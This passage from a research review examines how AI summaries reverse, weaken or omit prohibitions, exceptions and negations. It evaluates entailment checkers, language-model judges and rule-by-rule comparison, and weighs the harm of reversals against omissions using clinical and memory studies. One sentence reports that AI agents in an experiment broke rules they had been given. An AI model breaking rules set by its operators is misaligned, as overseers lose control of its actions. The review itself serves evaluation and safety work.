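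In Baral's test, a two-way entailment check was far more sensitive to the edits than any similarity score. Its score changed by 67% of its range, compared with less than 4% for BERTScore and sentence vectors. However, a two-way check requires each text to entail the other, and a summary can't entail a source that contains more information than it does. The suitable check for summaries is whether the source entails the summary, and that score changed by 42% of its range.

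Logic explains part of that gap. Someone who must do a thing may also do it, so "must" entails "may", and a rule for all drivers also holds for some of them. About a third of the edits weakened a sentence in one of these ways. A check that tests only whether the original entails the edited version should accept them, even though turning a duty into an option is a serious change. This explanation doesn't cover a dropped "not", because neither version entails the other.

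The entailment model also raised false alarms. Its average score for a sentence compared with itself was 0.78, when it should have been close to 1. The test included no correct paraphrases, so it does not show how often the model would reject them. Baral cautions that the model may have done well because its training data contains many similar edits.

### Combining sentences and passages

Many entailment models accept only a few hundred words at a time, so a long source has to go in as separate passages. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use a common procedure:

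1. For each summary sentence, a program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds their neighbours to form passages.
2. The model scores the summary sentence against each passage.
3. The sentence keeps its highest score.
4. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

Averaging sentence scores can hide a reversal. If nine sentences in a summary score 0.95 and one reversed sentence scores 0.05, the summary still averages 0.86. Using the lowest sentence score instead would give 0.05, but then one falsely low score would be enough to get a correct summary flagged.

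Keeping the highest passage score creates a different risk, because one supporting passage outweighs any that contradict the sentence. If the page was split just below its "do not" heading and a summary repeats the seizure list as advice, the checker would find support in the passage that has the list without the heading.

Mujahid and colleagues tested MiniCheck on human-written summaries of court judgments and found that its average score rose with more context. The score was 0.47 when it was given only the retrieved sentences, 0.60 with two neighbouring sentences on each side, and 0.84 with the full document. These summaries were presumably mostly faithful, so many of the low scores were false alarms caused by missing context.

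### Small detectors on summaries

Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, compared methods that run on an ordinary laptop. They used 2,000 summaries, about half of which contained errors that ChatGPT had planted. The table shows each method's AUC, the probability that a random faulty summary gets a higher alarm score than a random faithful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

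| Method | Source text compared | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | All | 0.563 |
| Sentence vectors | First 256 tokens | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | First 512 characters | 0.469 |
| Entailment model | First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| Entailment model and sentence vectors | As above | 0.574 |
| Entailment model | First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| Entailment model | First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| Entailment model, passage by passage | Up to 8,000 characters | 0.683 |

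The researchers concluded that none of the single-pass methods, which compare the summary with the source in one step, was usable for summaries. BERTScore flagged 99% of the faulty summaries, but it also flagged nearly all the faithful ones.

Half of the source documents had more than 3,458 characters, so the entailment model with an 800-character limit received less than a quarter of the text in each of them. If a ban appears after the cutoff, a summary that preserves it and one that reverses it are both neutral with respect to the opening paragraphs, so the model can't distinguish them.

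Doubling the input limit improved the results, but doubling it again made them worse because the typical input was then longer than the model's settings allow for. Checking each summary sentence against one 800-character passage at a time avoided both problems and gave the best result, but used about twenty times as much computing.

Length alone does not explain the results, since ROUGE-L was computed on the full text and still performed close to chance. The summaries were mostly correct, and their small factual changes barely affected the wording. The combination of entailment and sentence vectors reached 0.873 on short answers to questions, where an error makes up more of the text.

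The test covered planted errors of all kinds, so the detectors might do better or worse on negations alone. The models were also small and already a few years old.

### FactCC and artificial negations

Another approach is to train an entailment model on summaries rather than on general sentence pairs. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, did this with FactCC. Labelled examples were scarce, so they made their own from news articles:

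1. A program picked a sentence from an article and labelled it consistent with the article.
2. Translating the sentence into another language and back produced a paraphrase, which the program also labelled consistent.
3. Further programs swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or reversed the sentence by adding or removing "not". The results received the label inconsistent.
4. BERT learned to predict the label from the article and the sentence.

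One altered example changed "Snow was predicted" to "Snow wasn't predicted". The full set had about a million examples, half of them inconsistent.

FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 real summary sentences that the researchers labelled by hand. Balanced accuracy weights consistent and inconsistent sentences equally, so guessing scores 50%. The same BERT model trained on a general entailment dataset scored 52%. This test is weak evidence about negation, because the summarizers of the time got names, numbers and pronouns wrong much more often than negation. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors that no simple program could imitate.

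This kind of training could also teach a detector to treat "not" as a sign of inconsistency. Most sentences are affirmative, so a program that reverses sentences will add far more negations than it removes. Suppose 10 of 100 sampled sentences contain a "not". Reversing all 100 creates 90 new sentences with a "not", all labelled inconsistent. The 10 originals with a "not" are labelled consistent. A detector that flagged every sentence with a "not" would be right for 90% of them. The other kinds of example would weaken this pattern but not necessarily remove it. Crowd workers created a similar shortcut in SNLI, where negation words became a sign of contradiction.

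FactCC also takes the article as input, so it could learn a better rule and flag a "not" only if the article lacks it. That rule works for copied sentences but fails for many paraphrases. If the source says "avoid alcohol", the correct summary "do not drink alcohol" contains a "not" that the source lacks. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) notes that FactCC can't correctly classify heavily reworded summaries, though it does not say whether negation is the reason.

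Developers could counter the shortcut by adding correct sentences with new negations to the training data, such as "not unsafe" for "safe".

### A stress test with extra negations

Mujahid and colleagues tried to test for these false alarms. They had GPT-4o rewrite 711 human-written summaries of court judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers, each in seven ways meant to preserve its meaning. One rewrite added logically equivalent negations, so that "expensive" might become "not inexpensive". A reliable detector should give the original and the rewrite similar scores.

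The table shows average scores for the summaries of court judgments. BARTScore, the last detector, measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Negations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
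| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval handled every other kind of rewrite well, but their scores fell by half when the rewrite added negations. This may be a serious false-alarm problem.

But many of the rewrites seem to have changed the meaning. A separate entailment model compared each rewritten sentence with the original summary and labelled 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, depending on the dataset, compared with never much more than 5% of the other rewrites. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary keeps its meaning. The example they print contains plain reversals, though. The original states that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite states that they do not.

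In the legal summaries, 56% of the negated sentences received the contradiction label. As a rough calculation, suppose all of these were real reversals, and MiniCheck scored each of them 0 and the rest 0.84. Its average would be 0.44 × 0.84 = 0.37, close to the actual 0.40, so a detector with no false alarms could have produced this result. On the other two datasets, the same calculation gives lower averages than MiniCheck's, which would mean that it missed some reversals.

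The model that supplied the contradiction labels may itself be too sensitive to "not", so the true number of reversals is unknown. To count them accurately, people would need to check the negated sentences and remove those that no longer match the original.

The ordinary paraphrases are better evidence of false alarms. Only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences from the legal summaries received a contradiction label, yet AlignScore fell from 0.52 to 0.38 and SummaC-Conv from 0.33 to 0.21. MiniCheck and UniEval scores did not fall, so only some detectors have this weakness.

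### Choosing and using a detector

Developers often choose a detector by how well its scores agree with human ratings, but this can favour one that misses reversals. Baral also examined 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified and five law students had rated for legal accuracy. The difference in length between the original and simplified clauses predicted the ratings better (a correlation of 0.64) than two-way entailment (0.40) or the better of two BERTScore versions (0.48). The students had deducted points for each error, and the most common error was an omission, which shortens a clause. Length doesn't help detect a reversal, because changing "must" to "may" barely changes a clause's length.

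Because reversals are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct warnings. In the GPT-4 consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, about 0.4% of sentences had a negation error, or 40 in 10,000. A detector that caught 90% of these errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the other sentences would find 36 of the 40 but raise 498 false alarms, so only about one warning in 15 would be correct.

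Such a detector could not safely block or approve summaries by itself, but it could reduce the number of sentences a reviewer has to read from 10,000 to 534, with four reversals missed. Baral recommends this kind of use for legal texts, where the scores would be used to prioritize clauses for a person to check.

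## Detecting reversals with language-model judges and rule comparison

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions to check another model's text. Unlike most entailment models, it can read a long document at once and give reasons for its verdict. Large judges rarely accept a plain contradiction, but they are much worse at noticing omissions. This matters because omitting an exception can reverse a rule. Comparing the source's rules with the summary's, one by one, could catch more of these errors.

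### How a judge checks a summary

A common procedure has four steps:

1. A model splits each sentence of the summary into claims that make sense on their own.
2. A search finds the source passage most relevant to each claim, unless the judge receives the whole source.
3. The judge decides whether the source supports the claim.
4. A fixed rule combines the verdicts. Under a strict rule, a sentence is faithful only if the source supports every claim in it.

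In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a model split about 10,000 summary sentences into roughly five claims each. Under the strict rule, which requires every claim to pass, small error rates compound across that many claims. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of supported claims at random, a correct sentence with five claims would pass with probability 0.97⁵, or 86%, and a correct summary of ten such sentences with probability 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%.

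Models accurately split ordinary factual text into individual claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original text, three that the model had missed, and 13 that did not make sense on their own.

Exceptions are harder to split. The first sentence of the medicine leaflet might become two claims:

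- Adults may take two tablets a day.
- Adults with liver disease must not take the medicine.

The first claim is too broad without the second, but a summary that dropped the exception would contain the same first claim as a correct one. A judge that sees the claims one at a time has to give the first claim the same verdict whether or not the summary includes the exception, so it will either reject a correct summary or accept a faulty one.

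*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a partial remedy, checking the evidence again against the full original claim. One of its labels is for evidence that seems to support a claim until the context or a missing condition defeats it. Leaving sentences whole is also risky, because in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

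A summary that drops an exception is also easy to accept because its remaining words all come from the source. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists reliance on shared words and confusion over negation among the main errors of a small checking model.

### What happens when the summary contains a "not"

Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested whether judges can still recognize a hallucination in a negated text:

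1. GPT-4o added one "not" to texts from three hallucination datasets so that the correct label changed. A faithful text became false, and a hallucinated one became true.
2. Three more runs of GPT-4o checked each result. The researchers kept the 1,950 items, out of 6,257, that passed every check.
3. The researchers read all 1,950 and corrected 27 that were nonsensical or factually wrong.
4. Four small open models judged the original and negated versions.

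The resulting dataset is called NegHalu. The table shows the judges' accuracy on 400 summaries, half of them hallucinated, so guessing would score 50%. The last two columns also include answers to questions and dialogue replies, for a total of 600 faithful and 600 hallucinated texts after negation.

| Judge | Accuracy on original summaries | Accuracy on negated summaries | Faithful texts accepted | Hallucinations caught |
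|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 46.3% | 78 of 600 | 504 of 600 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 51.8% | 186 of 600 | 422 of 600 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 51.3% | 39 of 600 | 578 of 600 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.3% | 46.8% | 37 of 600 | 467 of 600 |

All four judges did about as well as guessing on negated summaries. They labeled most negated texts as hallucinated, whether or not the label was correct. Giving the judges more examples or telling them to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

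A judge with this bias would catch many invented prohibitions but would also flag most correct ones. The study did not test the opposite error, in which the summary drops a "not" that is in the source. Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. The denial of a fabricated claim can be true, but a strict judge should still call it unsupported if the source never mentions the subject.

Developers can test for this bias before they rely on a judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes tests with inverted texts, which should change the verdict, and paraphrases, which should not. For rules, some paraphrases should add or remove a "not", such as by changing "avoid alcohol" to "do not drink alcohol".

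### Contradicted claims and overstated ones

Larger judges do much better on plain contradictions. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on tasks involved in writing policy briefs, which summarize research for policymakers. In one task, the models decided whether a scientific paper supported or contradicted each of 850 claims. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each accepted only 0.24% of the contradicted claims, while Llama 3.1 8B accepted 18%. A second task, on policy recommendations, gave similar results. The NegHalu results are therefore a poor guide to how larger judges behave.

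However, Wu and colleagues report that leading models often label overstated or partly supported claims as fully supported. They give no rate for this, and their analysis of wrongly accepted claims covers only contradicted ones. The two findings are compatible because an overstated claim agrees with its source in everything except a limit or condition. For example, "Adults may take two tablets a day" is overstated if the leaflet excludes people with liver disease.

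### Asking the judge to name the error

A judge that answers only yes or no gives a reviewer little information. Bai and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to quote the relevant evidence, name the type of error, explain it and write a correction. The six error types include wrong names, wrong circumstances and reversed links between events, such as a cause presented as an effect.

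On 519 test items, the trained models identified the type correctly 91% and 92% of the time, averaged over the types. The best model without this training, GPT-4o, reached 65%. The gap was widest for reversed links, where the trained models scored 87% and 89%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27%, GPT-5 17% and OpenAI's o3 0%. A model that noticed an error but named the wrong type also failed, so the large models may have noticed errors that they misclassified. Judging from the percentages, the test included only about 30 reversed links.

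Most of the trained models' advantage disappeared on other data. Across six existing benchmarks with yes-or-no labels, the better trained model averaged 83.7 out of 100, and GPT-5 averaged 85.9. The trained models had learned from errors inserted by the same method as the test errors, which probably explains much of their lead on that test.

The output format made a large difference. When Bai and colleagues trained one of the models without the evidence quotations, its score fell from 91% to 70%, and without the sentence-by-sentence analysis it fell to 61%. A checker for rules could use the same format, but it would need new error types, because none of the six is specifically for a lost negation, a ban that became a permission, or a dropped exception.

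### Looking for what the summary leaves out

All of these judges start from the summary, so they have nothing to check when the summary omits a rule entirely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measures the consequences with 500 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single error, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

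The researchers tried eight versions of a judge and measured how often each gave the faulty note the lower score, counting ties as half. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The judges' success rates were 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for missing ones. Asking them to check for completeness as well as accuracy helped only slightly.

What helped more was to change the task. A model first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked whether each one was in the note:

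| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the best method missed more than 60% of the faulty notes. Both newer methods also failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere, though such an omission may be harmless in a clinical note. The ordinary judges could not reason before answering, so part of the improvement could come from the extra computation. But "is anything missing?" is clearly harder for a judge to answer than "does the note record a penicillin allergy?"

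### Comparing rules in both directions

Rule comparison applies the same idea to permissions, duties and prohibitions. It checks the source's rules against the summary and the summary's rules against the source:

1. A model extracts every rule from the source and records who it applies to, whether it permits, requires or forbids, the action, any conditions and any exceptions. It stores the original wording with each rule.
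2. In a separate call, the model extracts the summary's rules in the same format, without seeing the source or its list.
3. The system matches rules about the same action.
4. It compares the matched rules field by field and flags every difference.
5. It flags source rules without a match as missing and summary rules without a match as invented.

The leaflet contains three rules:

| Rule | Who | Type | Action | Exception |
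|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adults | May | Take two tablets a day | People with liver disease |
| 2 | Adults with liver disease | Must not | Take the medicine | None |
| 3 | Everyone taking the medicine | Must not | Drink alcohol | None |

If the model extracts all the rules correctly, the comparison finds each of the six errors from the leaflet example:

| Error in the summary | What the comparison flags |
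|---|---|
| Prohibition dropped | Rule 3 is missing. |
| Prohibition inverted | Rule 3 has changed from "must not" to "may". |
| Exception dropped | Rule 1 has lost its exception, and rule 2 is missing. |
| Scope shifted | Rule 3 now applies only to people with liver disease. |
| "Must not" weakened | Rule 2 has changed from "must not" to "should not". |
| Prohibition invented | The ban on driving has no match in the leaflet. |

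A perfect entailment check would catch only three of these errors: the inverted prohibition, the invented one and, if "adults" means all adults, the dropped exception. In practice, a check can miss the dropped exception if it receives only the passage on dosage. Rule comparison can catch this error in two places, because the leaflet also states the exception as a separate prohibition.

Comparing the fields word for word would raise false alarms, though. "Only adults without liver disease may take this medicine" expresses the same restriction as rules 1 and 2, but without an exception or "must not". The system should therefore subtract the exceptions from each group and compare the groups that remain. It should also treat "may not", "avoid" and "do not" as prohibitions where the context calls for it.

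Missing rules need sorting too, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A short answer about dosage doesn't have to include storage instructions. One reasonable policy is to prioritize changed rules and missing rules that limit something the summary permits. If the summary gives the adult dose as two tablets but omits the liver exception or the alcohol ban, that omission gets priority.

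The most serious weakness is the extraction step. If the model omits the liver exception when it extracts rules from the leaflet, a summary that also omits the exception will match those rules. The system therefore has to check the extracted rules against the source before comparing them with the summary.

### Nearest measured case

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) tested that kind of check on written policies about who may view or change records. The open model Qwen3.8-27B read 714 sentences from requirements documents for a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. For each sentence, it filled in a template with who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition.

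The extracted rules were faithful for 683 sentences (95.7%) and wrong for 31. The researchers graded the results themselves with help from a language model, but they did not see which system had produced each result.

Their check has two parts:

- In the model step, software turns each extracted rule back into a plain English sentence, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the source sentence states that rule.
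- Five fixed checks, which use no language model, look for signs of a misreading. One of them flags a sentence that contains a word such as "may" or "must" if the template records no permission or duty.

In the first test, the model step found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers or an earlier project had inserted into correct rules.

| Inserted error | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Permission and prohibition swapped | 120 | 100% |
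| Wrong response to an event | 50 | 100% |
| Wrong resource | 120 | 98.3% |
| Wrong person or role | 120 | 95.0% |
| Resource too broad | 120 | 90.8% |
| Wrong action | 120 | 86.7% |

The first row is encouraging, since the judge caught every reversal between permission and ban. It also flagged 4.5% of the 691 rules the researchers had left unchanged, and some of those it flagged seem to have contained real mistakes.

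Together, the two parts found 26 of the 31 real errors and sent 75 sentences (10.5%) to a person for review. With a different judge, gpt-oss-20b, they found 24 and sent 73. About a third of the sentences the first judge flagged contained an error, and another third had a minor problem, so reviewers would waste little time on false alarms.

These results are for single sentences that the model turned into a template. In a long guideline, a rule and its exception may be pages apart, and a summary may combine several rules in one sentence.

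### Why inserted errors are easier to find

The check detected 84% of the 31 real errors, but its detection rate was much lower outside one type of error. In 18 of the errors, the model had recorded a permission or duty merely as a fact about what the system contains. The check found 17 of these, mainly because the researchers had written fixed checks for such cases. It found only nine of the other 13.

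Four of those 13 were dropped conditions, and the check found only one of them. The 650 inserted errors included no dropped conditions, so the 94.6% does not measure how well the model step finds them.

The judge probably misses these errors because of the question it is asked. Suppose a policy lets students register until a deadline and the extracted rule is "students may register". A judge asked whether the policy states this rule could easily answer "yes". Directly comparing the conditions in the policy and the rule would reveal the missing deadline. Habib and colleagues also conclude that finding these errors requires a check that compares conditions and names with the sentence.

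Inserted errors also tend to stand out more than real ones. In four of the six categories, the researchers replaced the correct name with one that shared no word with it and did not already appear in the sentence. The real errors that the check missed stayed close to the source's wording.

In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination tests, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that planted errors reflect the method used to create them, so results may not carry over to errors that models make on their own. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare texts by their vectors. They easily recognized wrong answers taken from other questions but failed on answers in which ChatGPT had subtly changed the facts. The paper treats the ChatGPT answers as real hallucinations, but Belikova and Rykov classify that dataset as synthetic too, so the results suggest that subtle artificial errors can be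 far harder to find than other artificial errors.

Training on inserted errors can still be useful. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on inserted errors found all 20 real errors in 1,161 peer reviews of scientific papers. It also raised roughly 250 false alarms (a false-positive rate of 22.1%), so only about one flag in 14 was correct.

To test rule comparison fairly, researchers would need real summaries in which people had marked every lost condition and exception. Such errors may be rare, so researchers could create more by deleting exceptions from correct summaries and editing the remaining text so it reads naturally. They should report results for real and artificial errors separately.

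### What to do with a flag

In the access-control system, a reviewer sees each flagged rule with its source sentence and the judge's one-line reason, then approves or corrects the rule. The software enforces the policy only after the reviewer has cleared every flag. The reasons seem useful because, for 81% of the overly broad resources the judge found, they named both the wrong resource and the right one.

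A search engine or chatbot answers too quickly for human review. It could have the model rewrite the flagged sentence, but the rewrite might contain a new error. It is safer to replace the sentence with the source's rule, word for word, and add any missing rule that limits what the summary permits. For the summary that dropped the liver exception, the system would show, "Adults may take two tablets a day, except those with liver disease, who must not take it."

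The quotation has to include the whole rule. Google's seizure snippet repeated the hospital's words accurately but left out the "do not" heading, which reversed their meaning. The software should store each rule with its heading, conditions and exceptions, even if they appear in different parts of the page. Quoting also doesn't help if the source is outdated or about a different illness.

If the system can't recover the full rule, it could leave out the permission and direct the reader to the source. Habib and colleagues recommend a similar precaution because their enforcement software can't check conditions. Exporting every permission without its condition would have granted more access than the policy allowed in 98 of 715 cases (13.7%). Their stricter version withholds conditional permissions and applies conditional prohibitions at all times. This default is sensible for access to records,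 but in medicine, a ban without its condition could stop a patient from taking a drug they need.

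## Why a reversal can do more harm than an omission

The main argument that a reversal does more harm than an omission is that readers may act on the false statement. If a medicine leaflet forbids alcohol and its summary doesn't mention alcohol, the patient knows no more about drinking than before. They might follow their usual habits, guess, or ask a pharmacist. If the summary says drinking is fine, they have a reason to drink and less reason to ask, and they will assume the permission comes from the manufacturer.

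The argument applies when both errors concern the same rule and the same reader. The overall harm from each kind of error also depends on how common it is and how many people would have broken the rule anyway.

### Severity per error and in total

Doctors' ratings of GPT-4's consultation notes support the argument about individual errors, but not about total harm. Asgari and colleagues counted 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions, meaning errors that could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors rated 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But there were 3.4 times as many major omissions, so the two groups would do equal harm in total only if the average major hallucination did 3.4 times as much harm as the average major omission.

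The ratio of 2.6 covers all hallucinations. The totals don't show how many of the 56 negation errors were major, so we can't calculate a separate ratio for them. Negation errors may well be more severe than the average hallucination because, as Asgari and colleagues point out, a reader who was not at the consultation may be unable to tell which version of a fact is true.

Some of the difference in severity may come from where the errors occurred. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out the next steps for colleagues. Only 10% of major omissions concerned the plan or explanations to the patient, while 55% concerned the patient's current problem and 35% their background, such as past illnesses and medicines. An omission from the plan might be as serious as a hallucination there.

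The number of omissions may also be too high, because the doctors counted sentences of the conversation that were left out, and a patient can take several sentences to describe one symptom.

Which kind of error was more common depended on the prompt. The revised prompt still left 10 major omissions and one major hallucination, but the last prompt for the electronic record format left two major hallucinations and no major omissions. These numbers are small, but they show that omissions don't outnumber hallucinations in every system.

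The emergency department summaries support the argument less. On Williams and colleagues' 0-to-7 harm scale, contradictions and omissions had almost the same average rating, but omissions affected nearly five times as many summaries. Assuming one error per affected summary, the average potential harm would be 0.31 points per summary from omissions and 0.07 from contradictions. Only about four of the ten contradictions were reversals, so the result for reversals alone could differ.

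Some reversals hardly matter. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which tested summaries of intensive care records, found four hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries. One was that a patient was not to have a central line (a tube into a large vein), although the patient already had one. The study described all four as clinically minor. Anyone treating the patient could presumably see the line.

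All these ratings are judgments of the harm an error could do, not records of harm to patients. *Large language models in healthcare* reviewed 78 studies, of which only nine examined models in real clinical use. The rest used benchmarks, past records or simulated work, so there is little direct evidence of how much harm either kind of error causes.

### How many readers would break the rule anyway

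This example, with invented numbers, shows when a reversal is worse than an omission. Suppose 100 patients must not take a drug, and all of them would obey the ban if they read it. The table shows how many would take the drug after reading different summaries.

| Situation | Ban kept | Ban dropped | Ban reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few would take the drug without encouragement | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Most would take it anyway | 0 | 90 | 90 |
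| The reversed advice looks suspicious | 0 | 30 | 10 |

In the first situation, reversing the ban does three times as much harm as dropping it. In the second, the two errors do equal harm. In the third, reversing the ban does less harm than dropping it because the reversal prompts most readers to check.

To generalize, let k, d and r be the shares of patients who take the drug when the summary keeps, drops or reverses the ban. The harm of a reversal relative to an omission is:

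relative harm = (r − k) / (d − k)

Subtracting k excludes people who would ignore the ban even after reading it, since neither error changes what they do. If k is 10% in the first situation, the relative harm is 80/20, or 4 instead of 3.

The first situation could involve an unfamiliar medicine that patients would not take without advice, and the second a painkiller they already use or wine with dinner. Someone who asks how many tablets to take has probably already decided to take them. If the summary gives the dose but drops the ban, most will go ahead, and few more would do so if it wrongly said the medicine was allowed. Users of search engines and chatbots often ask how to do something they already plan to do, which makes a dropped ban more dangerous in an answer to them than in a general description of the drug.

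AI agents, too, can break a rule without being falsely told that they may. They did so in Chen's experiment, though it always gave them a reason to.

By the same formula, if a reversal does three times as much harm as an omission, reversals do more harm in total only if omissions are less than three times as common. In the recorded coding sessions, summaries omitted users' constraints 16 times as often as they contradicted them. Omissions would then have done about five times as much harm in total, provided that the omitted and contradicted constraints were equally important.

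The third situation may be less common than we would hope. If models mostly drop a "not" when it contradicts a familiar association, their errors will tend to match what readers already believe, as with the advice to cancer patients to avoid fatty food.

### Do readers believe the summary?

The argument for unequal harm assumes that a false statement influences people more than silence does. Spiro (2025), *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, supports this with an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results on four publicly debated topics. Some saw no AI summary, while others saw one that emphasized either health benefits or health harms. Those who read a summary had attitudes and intentions closer to its position than those who saw none.

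This only approximates a comparison of a reversal with an omission, because the control group had no summary. Someone who reads a summary with a missing warning may take the absence as reassurance. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

Scepticism may not protect readers much. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of product reviews, participants ranked the summaries below user reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants' rankings indicated. A wrong choice of product usually matters less than a wrong dose, and people may be more careful with medical advice.

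### A summary that changed what people remembered

A false summary can even affect people who have seen the original. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, tested this:

1. Participants watched a short animated video of a car that turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the video. The researchers had edited AI-written summaries so that some named the wrong sign.
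3. Participants answered 12 questions with two choices each, including one about the sign.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports an analysis of 328 people who had watched a video. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Overall, 96.6% of participants correctly remembered whether the video took place by day or at night, so they had not forgotten all of it.

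The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that this made no difference to how often people accepted the false detail.

The experiment changed a detail in a summary of a video, so it did not test the effect of reversing a statement in a summary of a document. A stop sign does impose a stricter rule than a yield sign, but participants had to say which sign they had seen, not what a driver had to do.

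The study also had no group whose summary left out the sign, so it can't show that a false detail is worse than a missing one. The accurate summaries may have reminded people of the right answer, which could explain some of the 39-point gap. Guessing would produce 50% correct answers, and if about half the participants read a misleading summary, chance could plausibly explain the difference between 50% and 44.8%. Some participants may therefore have been unsure which sign they had seen, rather than convinced they had seen the wrong one.

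People who ask a chatbot about a document have usually never read it, so they have no memory of it for the summary to distort. The experiment is more relevant to reviewers. A doctor who checks an AI-written note a day after a consultation could start to remember the consultation as the note wrongly describes it, and then approve the error.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory and influenced their view of the incident. Actively looking for errors in the report, or watching footage from a police officer's body camera, largely prevented these effects. This suggests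 asking reviewers of document summaries to look for mistakes and giving them the source, rather than relying on a label that says AI wrote the text, which did not help in the stop-sign experiment.

False information may be more persuasive in a conversation than in a summary. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and others did neither. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the misleading chatbots did the most to create false memories and weaken correct ones. The researchers designed these chatbots to mislead, so the result does not show how often ordinary mistakes would have this effect.

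### The case that omissions are worse

Omissions are more common and harder to notice, which supports the opposing argument. Sim and colleagues also prompted ChatGPT and Gemini to write 20 summaries of the two videos, each at least 300 words long. SmarterArticles reports that 19 of them did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details.

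Critical inaccuracies also appeared in 65% of the same summaries. One stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road, when the video clearly showed the pedestrian walking into it. These figures come from only two videos and one prompt, so they are a poor guide to error rates elsewhere, but they show that even a long summary can omit the main event.

A false statement at least gives the reader something to check. Someone who doubts a summary's claim that they can drink alcohol can look for "alcohol" in the leaflet. If the summary never mentions alcohol, they may not think to look. Automatic checks that start from the summary's statements can miss omissions for the same reason.

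Checking can therefore increase the omissions' share of the remaining harm. If a checker caught 80% of the 84 major hallucinations in the consultation notes and 30% of the 286 major omissions, about 17 hallucinations and 200 omissions would remain. There would then be about 12 major omissions for every major hallucination, up from 3.4.

Efforts to reduce hallucinations can also produce more omissions. In the intensive care study, the evaluators found no hallucinations in the summaries by ChatGPT and Llama 2, which were less comprehensive than GPT-4's. According to the study, these models made fewer factual statements and so had fewer opportunities to hallucinate. A developer who measures only false statements could mistake such a model for a safer one.

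However, readers know that summaries leave things out, and a cautious reader can ask a follow-up question about alcohol. If the summary wrongly says that alcohol is allowed, that question seems already answered. Omissions may also be easier to prevent. In the experiments with the electronic record format, changes to the prompt eliminated major omissions but barely reduced hallucinations. Reversals are never useful, but Asgari and colleagues point out that a useful summary has to omit something, so the right number of omissions depends on who will read it and why.

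The evidence suggests that reversing a rule usually does more harm than omitting it, but it does not support the claim that reversals do more harm overall. In both clinical studies, omissions accounted for more of the potential harm, mainly because there were so many.

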